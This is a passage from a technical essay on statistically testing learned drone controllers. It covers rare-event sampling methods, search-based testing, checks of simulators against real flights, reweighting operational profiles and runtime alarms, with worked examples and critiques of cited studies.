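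The estimate assumes that flights are independent draws from a fixed profile. Flights that share weather are not independent, which makes the estimate too low. If an unusual fog lasts all afternoon and five flights meet it, its cell contains five flights and does not count towards N_1, although the fog happened only once. The tester can correct for this by removing whole days instead of single flights. If 12 cells each contain five flights from a single day, in addition to the 30 flights that are alone in their cells, 90 of the 2,000 flights have no match on any other day, and the estimate rises from 1.5 to 4.5 percent.

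The estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides the conditions. In the four-cell version of the log, no cell contains exactly one flight, so the estimate is zero. This is correct but useless, because every possible flight falls in one of the four cells. For the same reason, the method cannot detect a condition the company doesn't record, so a flight past mirrored glass is simply counted in the cell for its wind and signal quality.

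Incident reports give some idea of what the grid leaves out. Suppose staff describe 40 unexpected events in a year, sorting them into kinds as they go, and 12 kinds occur only once. The Good–Turing estimate is that about 30 percent (12/40) of further unexpected events will be of a new kind. A company with such a record should not assume that its list of conditions is nearly complete.

### Making rare failures common in tests

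A company can know its operational profile well and still see too few failures in testing to estimate a failure rate. Suppose the wind changes direction in the last second before touchdown on 1 landing in 5,000, and the drone crashes on half of those landings. That makes 1 crash in 10,000 landings, so a test of 1,000 landings drawn from the profile would probably include no such crash.

Importance sampling means testing rare conditions more often than they occur and correcting the result. The tester draws conditions *x* from a test distribution *q* instead of the profile *p*, and estimates

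θ̂ = (1/*n*) Σ_j I_j *p*(x_j)/*q*(x_j),

where I_j is 1 if test *j* fails and 0 if it succeeds. The ratio *p*/*q* is the weight of the test. A condition that is a thousand times as common in the tests as in service gets a weight of one thousandth.

If the tester includes the wind shift in half of 1,000 simulated landings, each landing with the shift has a weight of 0.0002/0.5, or 0.0004. About 250 of these 500 landings crash, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0004/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 5.5 percent of its value. Drawing landings from the profile would take about 3.3 million simulations to reach the same precision.

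The saving depends on the tester guessing correctly where the failures are. Suppose landings without a wind shift also crash once in 50,000, which nobody suspects, so the true failure probability is 1.2 in 10,000. If the tester includes the shift in 99 percent of the 1,000 test landings to save effort, only about 10 lack it, and each of these has a weight of about 100.

In 4,999 out of 5,000 repetitions of this experiment, none of those 10 landings crashes. The estimate is then about 1 in 10,000, which is 17 percent too low, and its small standard error makes it look precise. In the remaining repetition, one landing crashes, which adds 100/1,000 to the estimate and makes it more than 800 times too high. The method is right on average over all the repetitions, but a tester who runs it once will almost certainly get the low estimate.

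The effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², where *w* is the weight of each test, is low when a few tests dominate the estimate. It is about 500 for the half-and-half design and about 10 for the lopsided one, although both use 1,000 landings. The tester can keep a few tests from dominating by drawing a fixed share of tests from the profile itself. If that share is half, no weight can exceed 2.

Weights are harder to control for a whole flight. If the simulator draws 100 successive gusts from an altered distribution, the weight of the flight is the product of 100 ratios. Even if every ratio is either 0.9 or 1.1, the product can range from 0.00003 to nearly 14,000. Altering a few important quantities, such as the strength and timing of one gust, is safer than altering every moment of the wind.

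The tester also has to know *q*. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers studying road vehicles sometimes know the test distribution and sometimes only approximate it. If the tester thinks a kind of test was twice as common as it was, each failure in that kind of test will count half as much as it should.

### Reaching one in a million by steps of one tenth

When nobody knows which conditions to emphasise, subset simulation finds them gradually, using a score for how close each flight came to failing. For a drone that might hit a wall, the score could be its smallest distance from the wall.

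The tester begins with 1,000 flights drawn from the profile and keeps the 100 that came closest, which in this invented example all passed within 8 metres. A program then makes small random changes to the conditions of those 100 flights to generate 1,000 flights that all come within 8 metres. It rejects a change if the new flight stays farther away than that, and otherwise accepts it with a probability that depends on how common the new conditions are in the profile. The closest 100 of the new flights set the next distance, and the process repeats.

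| Batch of 1,000 flights | Closest tenth comes within | Probability in service |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the profile | 8 m | 1 in 10 |
| All within 8 m | 5 m | 1 in 100 |
| All within 5 m | 3 m | 1 in 1,000 |
| All within 3 m | 1.5 m | 1 in 10,000 |
| All within 1.5 m | 0.5 m | 1 in 100,000 |
| All within 0.5 m | Hits the wall | 1 in a million |

The six batches use 6,000 flights. If the flights in each batch were independent, the standard error would be about 23 percent. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million flights to match that. The real error is larger, because flights made by small changes to other flights resemble one another.

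Multilevel splitting uses the same levels but copies flights while they are in progress. When a simulated drone comes within 8 metres of the wall, the simulator copies it ten times and continues each copy with different random gusts. It then does the same for any copy that comes within 5 metres. If a tenth of the flights reach the next level at each of six levels, the estimated probability is again 1 in a million. Each copy must preserve everything that affects the rest of the flight, including any memory the neural network keeps between steps.

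Splitting helps only if random events after the copy can still affect the outcome. If a crash depends on a badly attached parcel, all ten copies tend to end the same way because they carry the same parcel. Subset simulation can also vary how the parcel is attached.

Both methods also need a score that worsens gradually before a failure. A network that gives a wrong command only when the sun is at one angle may fly the drone perfectly at neighbouring angles. The flights closest to the wall would then not help testers find that failure.

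### Subset simulation for two aircraft

In *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation*, Mishra, Maskell and colleagues (2016) estimated how likely two aircraft are to pass within 500 feet of each other. They modelled each aircraft as a moving point, with no learned controller. In one example, the two aircraft fly towards each other at 150 knots on parallel tracks 1,000 metres apart, and one estimates the other's position, velocity and acceleration from noisy measurements.

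The program draws 100 possible states of the other aircraft from that estimate, projects each one 20 seconds ahead and records the smallest distance. None of the first 100 paths leads to a conflict. The program uses the ten paths with the smallest distances to generate another 100, and after four such rounds it has enough conflicts to stop. From these 500 paths, it estimates the probability of a conflict at 0.52 in 10,000. Plain sampling would have found an average of 0.03 conflicts in 500 paths, so it would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

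Mishra and colleagues also compared how much estimates from subset simulation and plain sampling vary from run to run. For a conflict with a probability of about 1 in 100, and with 10,000 samples, the standard deviation was 4 percent of the average for subset simulation and 48 percent for plain sampling. Plain sampling needed about a million samples to match subset simulation.

This saving is doubtful. At a probability of 1 in 100, plain sampling with 10,000 samples should vary by only about 10 percent. It would vary by 48 percent at a probability of about 1 in 2,300. One explanation is that the conflict was much rarer than subset simulation indicated.

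An introductory example in the same paper supports that explanation. It estimates how often a random point lands in a small circle. The exact answer is about 2.5 in 10,000. Plain sampling with 100,000 points gives 1.5 in 10,000, and subset simulation gives 200 in 10,000. The published rule for accepting new points favours those near the centre of the circle, whereas the standard method keeps the original probabilities and only excludes points beyond the current threshold. The rule for aircraft contains a similar term, so the aircraft estimates may also be too high.

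Low variation between runs does not rule out such an error, because every run can be wrong in the same direction. Before using subset simulation for a drone, a tester should try it on a failure common enough to measure with plain sampling and check that the two estimates agree.

### The profile still has to be right

Importance sampling and subset simulation both estimate the failure probability for the profile that the tester supplies. If the profile gives a condition the wrong weight, running more tests brings both estimates closer to a wrong answer. Failures in a condition that the profile gives zero probability don't add to either estimate.

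Importance sampling makes it easier to correct a failure estimate when the operational profile was wrong. A tester who has stored the test distribution and the conditions and outcome of every test can reweight the results without simulating more flights. This works only if the original tests covered the conditions that matter more under the new profile well enough. Estimates from subset simulation are harder to correct because the old profile determined the thresholds and the flights in every batch after the first.

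### Searching for conditions nobody listed

In search-based testing, a program creates a test, a simulator runs it, and the program uses the outcome to create a harder one. The aim is to find failures that engineers would not have thought to test for.

*Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) describes Surrealist, a search tool that can start from a real flight log. The drone in the experiments used PX4-Avoidance, camera-based obstacle-avoidance software for the open-source PX4 autopilot. Because this software is conventional rather than learned, the results show what the search can do but not how often a learned controller would fail.

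To recreate a logged flight, the tool adjusts the size, position and angle of simulated obstacles until the simulated path matches the real one. The test case was a flight around a cargo container in an empty car park. Starting from a poor guess, the search reduced the largest gap between the paths, matched point by point, from 6.87 to 1.14 metres. The remaining gap was close to the difference between repeated simulations of the same flight.

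Ten repetitions of the search produced similar paths with obstacles that differed. A tester therefore cannot determine from a flight log what was around the drone, and should not enter the recreated obstacle in the profile as a measured one.

The tool can also make a safe scene dangerous. To test this, MazraehKhatiri started from an invented scene rather than the car-park log. In the invented scene, the drone safely passed a large building at a distance of 3.4 metres. The search added a second obstacle and moved it around until it found positions where the drone hesitated between the two obstacles, which took about 37 trial scenes on average. When these scenes were run repeatedly, the drone crashed in an average of 25 percent of runs and came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in 84 percent.

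Since 2024, researchers have entered similar tools in a drone testing competition. Each tool places boxes along a mission for PX4-Avoidance and scores points when the drone comes within 1.5 metres of a box. According to MazraehKhatiri, the first two years attracted 11 tools, which used methods ranging from evolutionary search to large language models. The 2025 rules allowed up to three boxes per test and 20 tests per set, and scored variety separately from failures.

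*Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, 2026) describes a program that generates random layouts of two boxes and uses a small neural network, trained for the purpose, to predict how close the drone would come to them. To reduce the number of slow simulations, the program discards the layouts predicted to be safe and simulates the rest. On three competition missions, the drone came within 1.5 metres of a box in 375 of 900 simulations (42 percent), compared with about 10 percent for random layouts chosen with some expert knowledge.

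The comparison somewhat favours the method. The random layouts were for a different, simpler mission, and the network needed 2,716 of those simulations for training and validation. Including these, the method found 640 close passes in 3,616 simulations, or 18 percent. The network's typical error on the competition missions was 0.7 to 1.5 metres, which is large compared with a 1.5-metre threshold.

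Shrinah and colleagues then recalculated the competition scores to compare their method with earlier entrants, so the results are unofficial. Under the 2025 rules, further simulation confirmed 58 of their 60 selected tests as close passes, compared with 40 of 60 for the tool PALM. Their figure was the same under the 2026 rules, compared with 43 of 56 for another tool, Intelligent-UAV-Gen. Their method ranked first overall for 2025 and second for 2026.

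PALM tied for fifth of seven in 2025 despite its 40 close passes, because the scoring also rewards simple, quick and varied tests. In 2026, Shrinah and colleagues' method produced the most varied obstacles of any entrant but some of the least varied flight paths. Many of its 58 close passes may therefore come from the same weakness in slightly different surroundings, so the number of failed tests is a poor measure of the number of faults.

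These searches can only cover conditions that someone built into the simulator. A program that moves boxes can find a dangerous arrangement that nobody had imagined, but it will never find ice on the propellers or mirrored glass. Testers have to learn about those conditions from incident reports, real flights and people who know the site.

### Giving a discovered failure a frequency

A search selects tests that the drone is likely to fail, so its failure rate has no fixed relation to the rate in service. With the same drone in the same streets, a less effective search might have produced a figure of 10 percent instead of 42 percent for simulations that came too close. A search that finds no failures in 1,000 tests also does not support an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate in service, because the formula for that limit requires tests drawn from the operational profile.

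The same caution applies to other figures calculated from such tests. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) simulated over 5,000 flights designed to challenge PX4-Avoidance, and used them to develop a monitor that warns of danger when steering commands become erratic. At best, 74 percent of its warnings of unsafe flight were correct, and it caught 87 percent of unsafe cases.

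Suppose half of the flights in such a set are unsafe, and the monitor catches 87 percent of them but also warns on 31 percent of safe flights. About 74 percent of its warnings are then correct. In a service where only 1 flight in 1,000 is unsafe, about 0.3 percent of the same monitor's warnings would be correct, because unsafe flights are 500 times rarer.

The tester has to place a discovered failure in the operational profile to estimate how often it will occur. Suppose a search finds that the drone crashes between two buildings 4 metres apart. The tester defines a new cell, for example flights through gaps of 3 to 5 metres, and uses maps and flight plans to estimate how many flights pass through such a gap, say 3 in 10,000. The tester then simulates new flights drawn from that cell, with gap widths and winds in the proportions found on real routes. If a quarter of them crash, the cell adds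 0.75 failures per 10,000 flights. If only 3 flights in a million pass through such a gap, the cell adds a hundredth as many.

The new flights are necessary because the search picked its scene for being unusually bad, and neighbouring scenes may be much safer. Khatiri and colleagues also point out that the same test can pass in one run and fail in the next, so when a scene is selected after one crash, that crash may have been partly due to chance.

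### When search beats testing by use

Search also finds faults for engineers to fix, and its value for this purpose depends on how much safer the fixes make the drone in service. In 1998, Frankl, Hamlet, Littlewood and Strigini proposed a model for comparing test methods on this basis. Zhao and colleagues restated it for road vehicles in 2025.

In the simplest version, the software has one fault, which causes a failure on a fraction *q* of uses. Testers run *t* tests. If any of them fails, engineers remove the fault completely, and otherwise it stays. With tests drawn from the profile, the fault survives with probability (1 − *q*)^*t*, so the expected failure probability afterwards is

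*q*(1 − *q*)^*t*.

If each test in a search triggers the fault with probability *d*, the result is *q*(1 − *d*)^*t*. When every part of the search is equally likely to trigger the fault, search gives the safer product exactly when *d* is greater than *q*.

Real software has several faults, and a search may find some more easily than others. Suppose a drone has one fault that appears in narrow gaps and another that appears when a parcel swings in calm air. An obstacle search triggers the gap fault in 1 test in 10 and the parcel fault in 1 in 100,000. The table applies the model to two companies with different routes and loads.

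| | Company with open routes | Company with narrow streets |
|---|---|---|
| Gap fault causes a failure on | 1 flight in a million | 1 flight in 10,000 |
| Parcel fault causes a failure on | 1 flight in 1,000 | 1 flight in 100,000 |
| Failures per 10,000 flights before testing | 10.0 | 1.1 |
| After 2,000 search tests and repairs | 9.8 | 0.1 |
| After 2,000 tests drawn from the profile and repairs | 1.4 | 0.9 |

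For the company with open routes, the search is almost certain to find the gap fault, but fixing it hardly changes the failure rate. Tests drawn from the company's operational profile would probably find the parcel fault, which causes nearly all of the company's failures. For the company with narrow streets, the gap fault is the main danger, and the search finds it so that it can be fixed, while 2,000 ordinary flights would probably miss it.

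Most of the faults in the IBM software Adams studied were obscure "5,000-year" faults, which suggests that the first company's situation may be common. Zhao and colleagues point out that finding only such faults through a search may improve safety less than finding a few "5-year" faults through ordinary use. Removing one 5-year fault prevents as many failures as removing a thousand 5,000-year faults.

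Rare faults appear sooner in a large fleet. A thousand drones that each fly eight hours a day accumulate about 333 years of flight in a year, so a fault that occurs on average once per 5,000 years of flight would appear about every 15 years. Such a fault may still be worth searching for if it could kill someone.

The model assumes that a repair removes the fault and adds no new one. This is more realistic for a corrected line of code than for a retrained network. Engineers who retrain a controller on hundreds of crashes from narrow gaps may make it worse at carrying a parcel in calm air. The obstacle search would almost never reveal this, so they also need to fly the retrained version through tests drawn from the operational profile.

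## When simulation or later flights depart from the profile

Suppose the company's drones crash more often in service than the weighted sum predicted. If the simulator was inaccurate, the cell failure probabilities θ_i were wrong from the start, and the company has to correct the simulator and repeat the tests. If the drones now fly in different conditions, the usage weights p_i have changed, and the old test results may still be usable. Retraining the controller changes the θ_i even if the simulator is accurate and the drones fly the same routes in the same weather.

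### Comparing a simulator with real trials

In their 2025 paper on road vehicles, Zhao and colleagues propose a measure called risk estimation fidelity. The tester estimates the failure probability from real trials (θ̂_r) and from simulated ones (θ̂_s), using the same method for both. The simulator passes if

P(|θ̂_s − θ̂_r| < ε) > 1 − α,

where ε is the largest acceptable difference and 1 − α is the required confidence.

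Their example counts near misses as failures. There are 17 in 500 real trials (0.034) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (0.0225), so the simulated rate is 0.0115 lower. The tester wants 95 percent confidence that the two agree within 0.02. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.034 × 0.966/500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775/2,000) ≈ 0.0088.

If the difference follows a normal curve centred on −0.0115, the probability that it lies between −0.02 and 0.02 is about 0.83, so the simulator fails.

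The gap between the estimates combines the simulator's bias with the sampling errors of both sets of trials. More simulation reduces only the simulator's sampling error. In the example, the tester doubles the simulated trials to 4,000 and finds 102 near misses, which raises the probability to 0.91. Most of that rise comes from a chance increase in the simulated rate, from 0.0225 to 0.0255. If the rate had stayed at 0.0225, the probability would have been 0.84, and even unlimited simulation would have raised it only to 0.85, because the 500 real trials contribute most of the sampling error.

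The tester then improves the simulator, and the new version barely passes, with 58 near misses in 2,000 trials. A final run of 50,000 trials puts the simulated rate between 0.0269 and 0.0298. That interval applies only to the simulator, and the 500 real trials are consistent with any rate from about 0.018 to 0.050. If the tester adjusted the simulator to match those same 500 trials, some of the agreement comes from that adjustment, and new real trials would be a better check.

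Zhao and colleagues warn that when failures are rare, a small real sample will usually contain none. At the four-cell drone's rate of 4.39 failures per 10,000 flights, 500 real flights have an 80 percent chance of containing no failure. A simulator in which the drone never crashed would then match the real flights perfectly, with a calculated standard error of zero. The tolerance of 0.02 would also be useless for this drone, because it is about 45 times the failure probability. Zhao and colleagues say that showing a simulator is faithful also requires evidence about its physical models and how well its developers built it.

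Counting near misses provides more data than counting crashes, but a simulator might match the number of near misses and not the share that end in a collision. Simulated and real flights can also have similar failure totals but very different failures. Suppose a simulator puts the failure probability of ordinary flight at 3.1 in 10,000 instead of 1, and never crashes the drone when gusts and a poor signal coincide. It still gives the correct θ of 4.39 per 10,000, but its estimate would be badly wrong for a company that flies more often among tall buildings. Testers should compare results cell by cell where they have enough real flights, and worry more about real failures that the simulator misses than about false ones it produces, although the measure treats both errors alike.

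### Gaps between simulated and real drones

In *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) flew a small Crazyflie quadrotor through the same arrangement of obstacles in simulation and in reality. A network trained only to copy an expert controller was safe in 41 percent of 100 simulated runs but in only 3 of 12 real ones (25 percent). For a second network, they pushed the expert towards obstacles during the demonstrations, so that the network also learned how to recover. It was safe in 73 percent of simulated runs and 9 of 12 real ones (75 percent).

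Twelve runs are too few to measure either gap. A network with a true success rate of 41 percent would succeed in three or fewer of 12 runs about one time in five, and 9 successes in 12 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 43 to 95 percent. Qiu and colleagues got better evidence from a replay. When they restarted the simulation from just before a real collision, the first network avoided the obstacle. They attribute the different outcome to differences in the drone's dynamics, sensor noise, imperfect actuation and obstacle shapes. If the second network did cope better with these differences, a simulator that is accurate enough for one controller may not be accurate enough for another.

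How accurately a simulation needs to model wind probably depends on the drone. *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (Huang, 2026) tested learned controllers in calm air and four kinds of simulated wind, from single smooth gusts to a detailed simulation of turbulent airflow. On a 0.83-kilogram racing drone, each controller's crash count varied by at most four in 50 flights across these conditions. On a 27-gram drone, the average wind speed at which half the flights crashed was between 7.4 and 8.9 metres per second, depending on the controller, and every controller failed at 12 metres per second. A wind of 8 metres per second accelerated the small drone at about 8 metres per second squared and the racing drone at 0.5.

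Huang concludes that testers should put more effort into simulating wind realistically when wind affects the drone more strongly. The racing drone results are less reassuring for a claim of 1 failure in 10,000, because 50 flights per condition are too few to reveal differences that small. The simulator also applied the wind's drag at the drone's centre of mass, so a gust could not tip the drone by hitting one side harder than the other. The study included no real flights to check whether this mattered.

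Some simulators represent wind much more crudely. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds random noise of 5 percent to the drone's movement at each time step to simulate both wind and control errors. The controller crashed in 8 of 1,000 simulated runs at a top speed of 1 metre per second. If the noise is independent from step to step, it mostly cancels out. After 100 steps, the drone would typically be off course by about 0.5 percent of the distance flown, whereas a steady 5 percent push would put it off by 5 percent. The simulated crash rate could therefore underestimate crashes in a place with long gusts.

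Motors and sensors cause other gaps. According to *AirGym* (2025), a controller can hold its height in simulation by changing thrust very rapidly, then crash a real quadrotor because the motors cannot keep up. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* found its largest discrepancy in how far the drone drifted, and attributes it mainly to the optical-flow sensor, which estimates motion from the changing image of the ground. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* adds that voltage fluctuations and complex airflow can take a real drone into states that its controller was poorly trained for in simulation.

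Simulation can match flight closely on one measure and poorly on another. In *ASTER* (2026), a learned controller flew a quadrotor with a hanging load around a track. On two measures, neither of them a failure rate, top speeds in simulation and reality differed by no more than 6 percent, but a single real loop took 1.34 seconds, 37 percent longer than the 0.98 seconds in simulation.

For terrain and satellite positioning, the best evidence comes from drones with conventional flight software. In *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations*, Russell Bernal, Petterson and colleagues (2025) flew over a farm where their terrain model put the ground at 274 to 275 metres above sea level. One drone on the ground reported an altitude of 280 metres in one test and 270 to 272 metres in another on the same day. In other tests with poor satellite geometry, the drone consistently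 flew too far left and once almost hit trees. A simulator that draws a new, independent position error for every reading would not reproduce such an offset, because the errors would average out. To reproduce it, the tester should draw part of the error once per flight and keep it until landing.

Russell Bernal and colleagues also tested two drones that exchanged the location of a person on the ground. The test passed repeatedly when the real onboard computers controlled simulated drones. In the field, different communication delays caused some messages to be lost, so the team had to change the software. Connecting real hardware to a simulator therefore does not guarantee realistic timing.

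### Reweighting test results for new use

If only the usage weights have changed, the company can put the new ones into the same sum. Suppose gusts rise from 5 to 15 percent of flights in the four-cell example, and ordinary flight falls from 94 to 84 percent. Then

θ = 0.84 × 0.0001 + 0.15 × 0.002 + 0.009 × 0.005 + 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.000629.

The estimate rises from 4.39 to 6.29 failures per 10,000 flights without any new tests. Its standard error due to the limited number of tests rises only from 0.97 to 1.08.

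This works if the controller and drone are the same and the tests in each cell still resemble the service flights in that cell. The company also has to update every weight that has changed. The calculation above leaves the share of flights with both gusts and a poor signal at 0.1 percent, although gusts have become three times as common. If gusts have also become three times as common among flights with a poor signal, that share is 0.3 percent and θ is 10.2 per 10,000.

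Reweighting fails if the gusts also become stronger. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 tests in the gust cell used moderate gusts and produced 9 failures, while the other 1,000 used strong gusts and produced 11, so the cell's failure probability was 0.002. If half of the gusty flights in service now meet strong gusts, that probability rises to 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.011, or 0.006. With gusts at 15 percent of flights, θ is then 12.3 per 10,000, about twice the reweighted estimate.

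A tester who recorded the gust strength in every test can split the cell by gust strength and reweight the two parts. The estimate for strong gusts would still have a standard error of about 30 percent, because it depends on only 11 failures. If the new gusts are stronger than any in the tests, the company needs new tests. Performance can change quickly with wind: Huang's 27-gram drone went from crashing half the time to failing every time when the average wind rose by 3 to 5 metres per second.

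The same calculation helps to explain an unexpected failure rate. Suppose 100 of the next 100,000 flights fail. The old weights predicted 44 failures, and the new ones predict 63. Chance variation and the limited number of tests together give a standard deviation of about 13, so more frequent gusts and this uncertainty are unlikely to explain all 100 failures. If most of the extra failures happened in strong gusts, the company should first check whether those gusts have become more common within the cell. If the drones fail more often than they did in tests under the same conditions, the simulator is probably wrong.

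To do this, the company needs to record the conditions of each failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* finds that records with too little detail can lead to "dangerously optimistic" conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them conservatively.

### Updating the weights from a fleet

Logs from a whole fleet reveal a change in use sooner than logs from one drone. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* adds the new counts from every vehicle to the old ones. If o_i of the O earlier demands fell in cell i, and u_i of the U new ones do, the updated weight is

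p_i′ = (o_i + u_i)/(O + U).

The tester recalculates the risk and adds tests to the cells that have become more likely. For a cell with t_i tests and no failures, the method estimates the failure probability as 1/(t_i + 2). If a gust cell had 10,000 failure-free tests and its weight tripled, its estimated contribution to the risk would also triple. About 20,000 more failure-free tests would return it to its old level.

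The paper tested this with simulated cars that moved from one city to another. Adding a small, fixed number of tests at regular intervals slowed the rise in estimated risk, but the estimate eventually exceeded the limit. Adding as many tests as the limit required kept the estimate below it. However, passing more tests lowers only the estimate. If the second city is more dangerous for the cars, they will crash more often there however many tests they pass, unless the tests reveal faults that engineers then fix.

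Old data can also hide a recent change. Suppose a log has 100,000 flights, 5 percent of them with gusts, and the fleet adds 10,000 more, 15 percent of them with gusts. The formula puts the new weight at only 5.9 percent, which gives a θ of about 4.6 per 10,000 instead of 6.3. Counting recent flights more heavily would correct the weight faster, but a few windy weeks could then look like a permanent change.

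A fleet average can be wrong for any new site. In the car experiment, the profile had converged on the first city's traffic before the move. Suppose a drone company has ten equally busy depots. Nine have gusts on 5 percent of flights, and a new one on the coast has them on 25 percent. If the extra gusts replace ordinary flight, the fleet averages 4.8 failures per 10,000 flights, but the coastal depot has 8.2. The company could meet a promise of fewer than 5 failures per 10,000 flights on average while people near the coast faced a much higher rate. It should calculate θ separately for each depot.

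The update also assigns no tests to an event until a vehicle in the fleet has encountered it, because the paper treats an event that hasn't yet happened as a cell with a count of zero.

### Detecting flights outside the tested profile

An alarm can warn that a flight has gone outside the conditions the company tested. The simplest kind compares the wind, payload and other readings with the test records. It has to check combinations of readings as well as the limits for each one.

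A drone can stay within its permitted conditions and still meet something its controller has not learned to handle. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a rare traffic sign that appears in only a few training images. The sign is within the car's operational design domain, but the network may not have learned to recognise it. A drone with a camera might have the same problem with snow on a landing pad.

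According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), EASA's guidance on monitoring covers a system's inputs, its outputs and its internal representation of the situation. The paper focuses on the internal representation because an image can look normal and produce a confident answer even when the network has not found the features it needs. The proposed monitor checks for those features and discards the network's answer if they are missing. A drone would then need another way to land, and the company would have to add these fallback landings to its profile and tests.

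Khatiri and colleagues developed an alarm for PX4-Avoidance that monitors the system's outputs. They trained an autoencoder to reconstruct the steering commands of normal flights, so it reconstructs erratic commands poorly. On average, the alarm detected the first erratic commands about 46 seconds before the drone came within a metre of an obstacle. But between 11 and 36 percent of unsafe states in their two sets of simulated flights followed no significant sign of erratic steering, so an alarm based only on that sign would miss them. Such an alarm might also miss a learned controller that flies smoothly into a glass wall after mistaking it for sky.

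An alarm that checks one flight at a time also cannot detect a change in the usage weights. If the share of gusty flights rises from 5 to 15 percent, each gusty flight may still resemble those in the tests. The company has to count the flights in each cell over time and compare the counts with the profile, treating flights on the same day as a group.

### What to test again after retraining

Retraining can change a network's output in every condition, so the company in the four-cell example has to repeat all 40,000 simulated flights. It can keep the usage weights if they describe external conditions and the new version will fly on the same days and routes.

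Flying the old and new versions of the controller through the same simulated conditions shows what has changed. Suppose each version fails on 20 of 10,000 gusty flights, but only 5 of those flights are the same for both. The overall failure rate is unchanged, but the new version fails on 15 flights that the old one completed. Engineers should repeat those 15 flights several times to separate a new weakness from chance, then look for what the failures have in common.

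MazraehKhatiri proposes turning failures in service into simulated tests for later versions. ANYbotics, which makes four-legged robots, adopted simulated obstacle tests from this work as a check before each release, and later cut the time to run them from hours to minutes. A similar set of tests for a drone would help catch old faults that return. To estimate the new version's failure rate, the developer still needs test flights drawn from the drone's operational profile and kept out of training.

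The table summarises which evidence the company can keep after different changes.

| Change | Usage weights | Simulated tests | Comparison with real flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gusts become more common but no stronger | Update | Keep | Keep |
| Gusts become stronger than any tested | Update | Add tests in stronger gusts | Extend to stronger gusts |
| Engineers correct the simulator | Keep | Repeat | Repeat |
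| Engineers retrain the controller | Keep if the same flights go ahead | Repeat | Repeat |

The comparison with real flights belongs in the last row because a new controller may depend on different simulator errors. For example, it may have learned to change thrust faster than real motors can follow. Engineers also need to check any alarm based on steering commands, since an autoencoder trained on the old version's commands may flag the new version's normal commands as erratic.

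Some controllers retrain themselves during a flight. In *Learning on the Fly* (2025), a quadrotor hovering in the wind from a fan adapted after two or three updates to its network. The tester of such a controller has to evaluate the starting network together with the procedure that updates it, and reset the network before each flight. If the drone keeps its updates from one flight to the next, the flights are not independent, and a failure rate measured over the first hundred may not apply to the next hundred.
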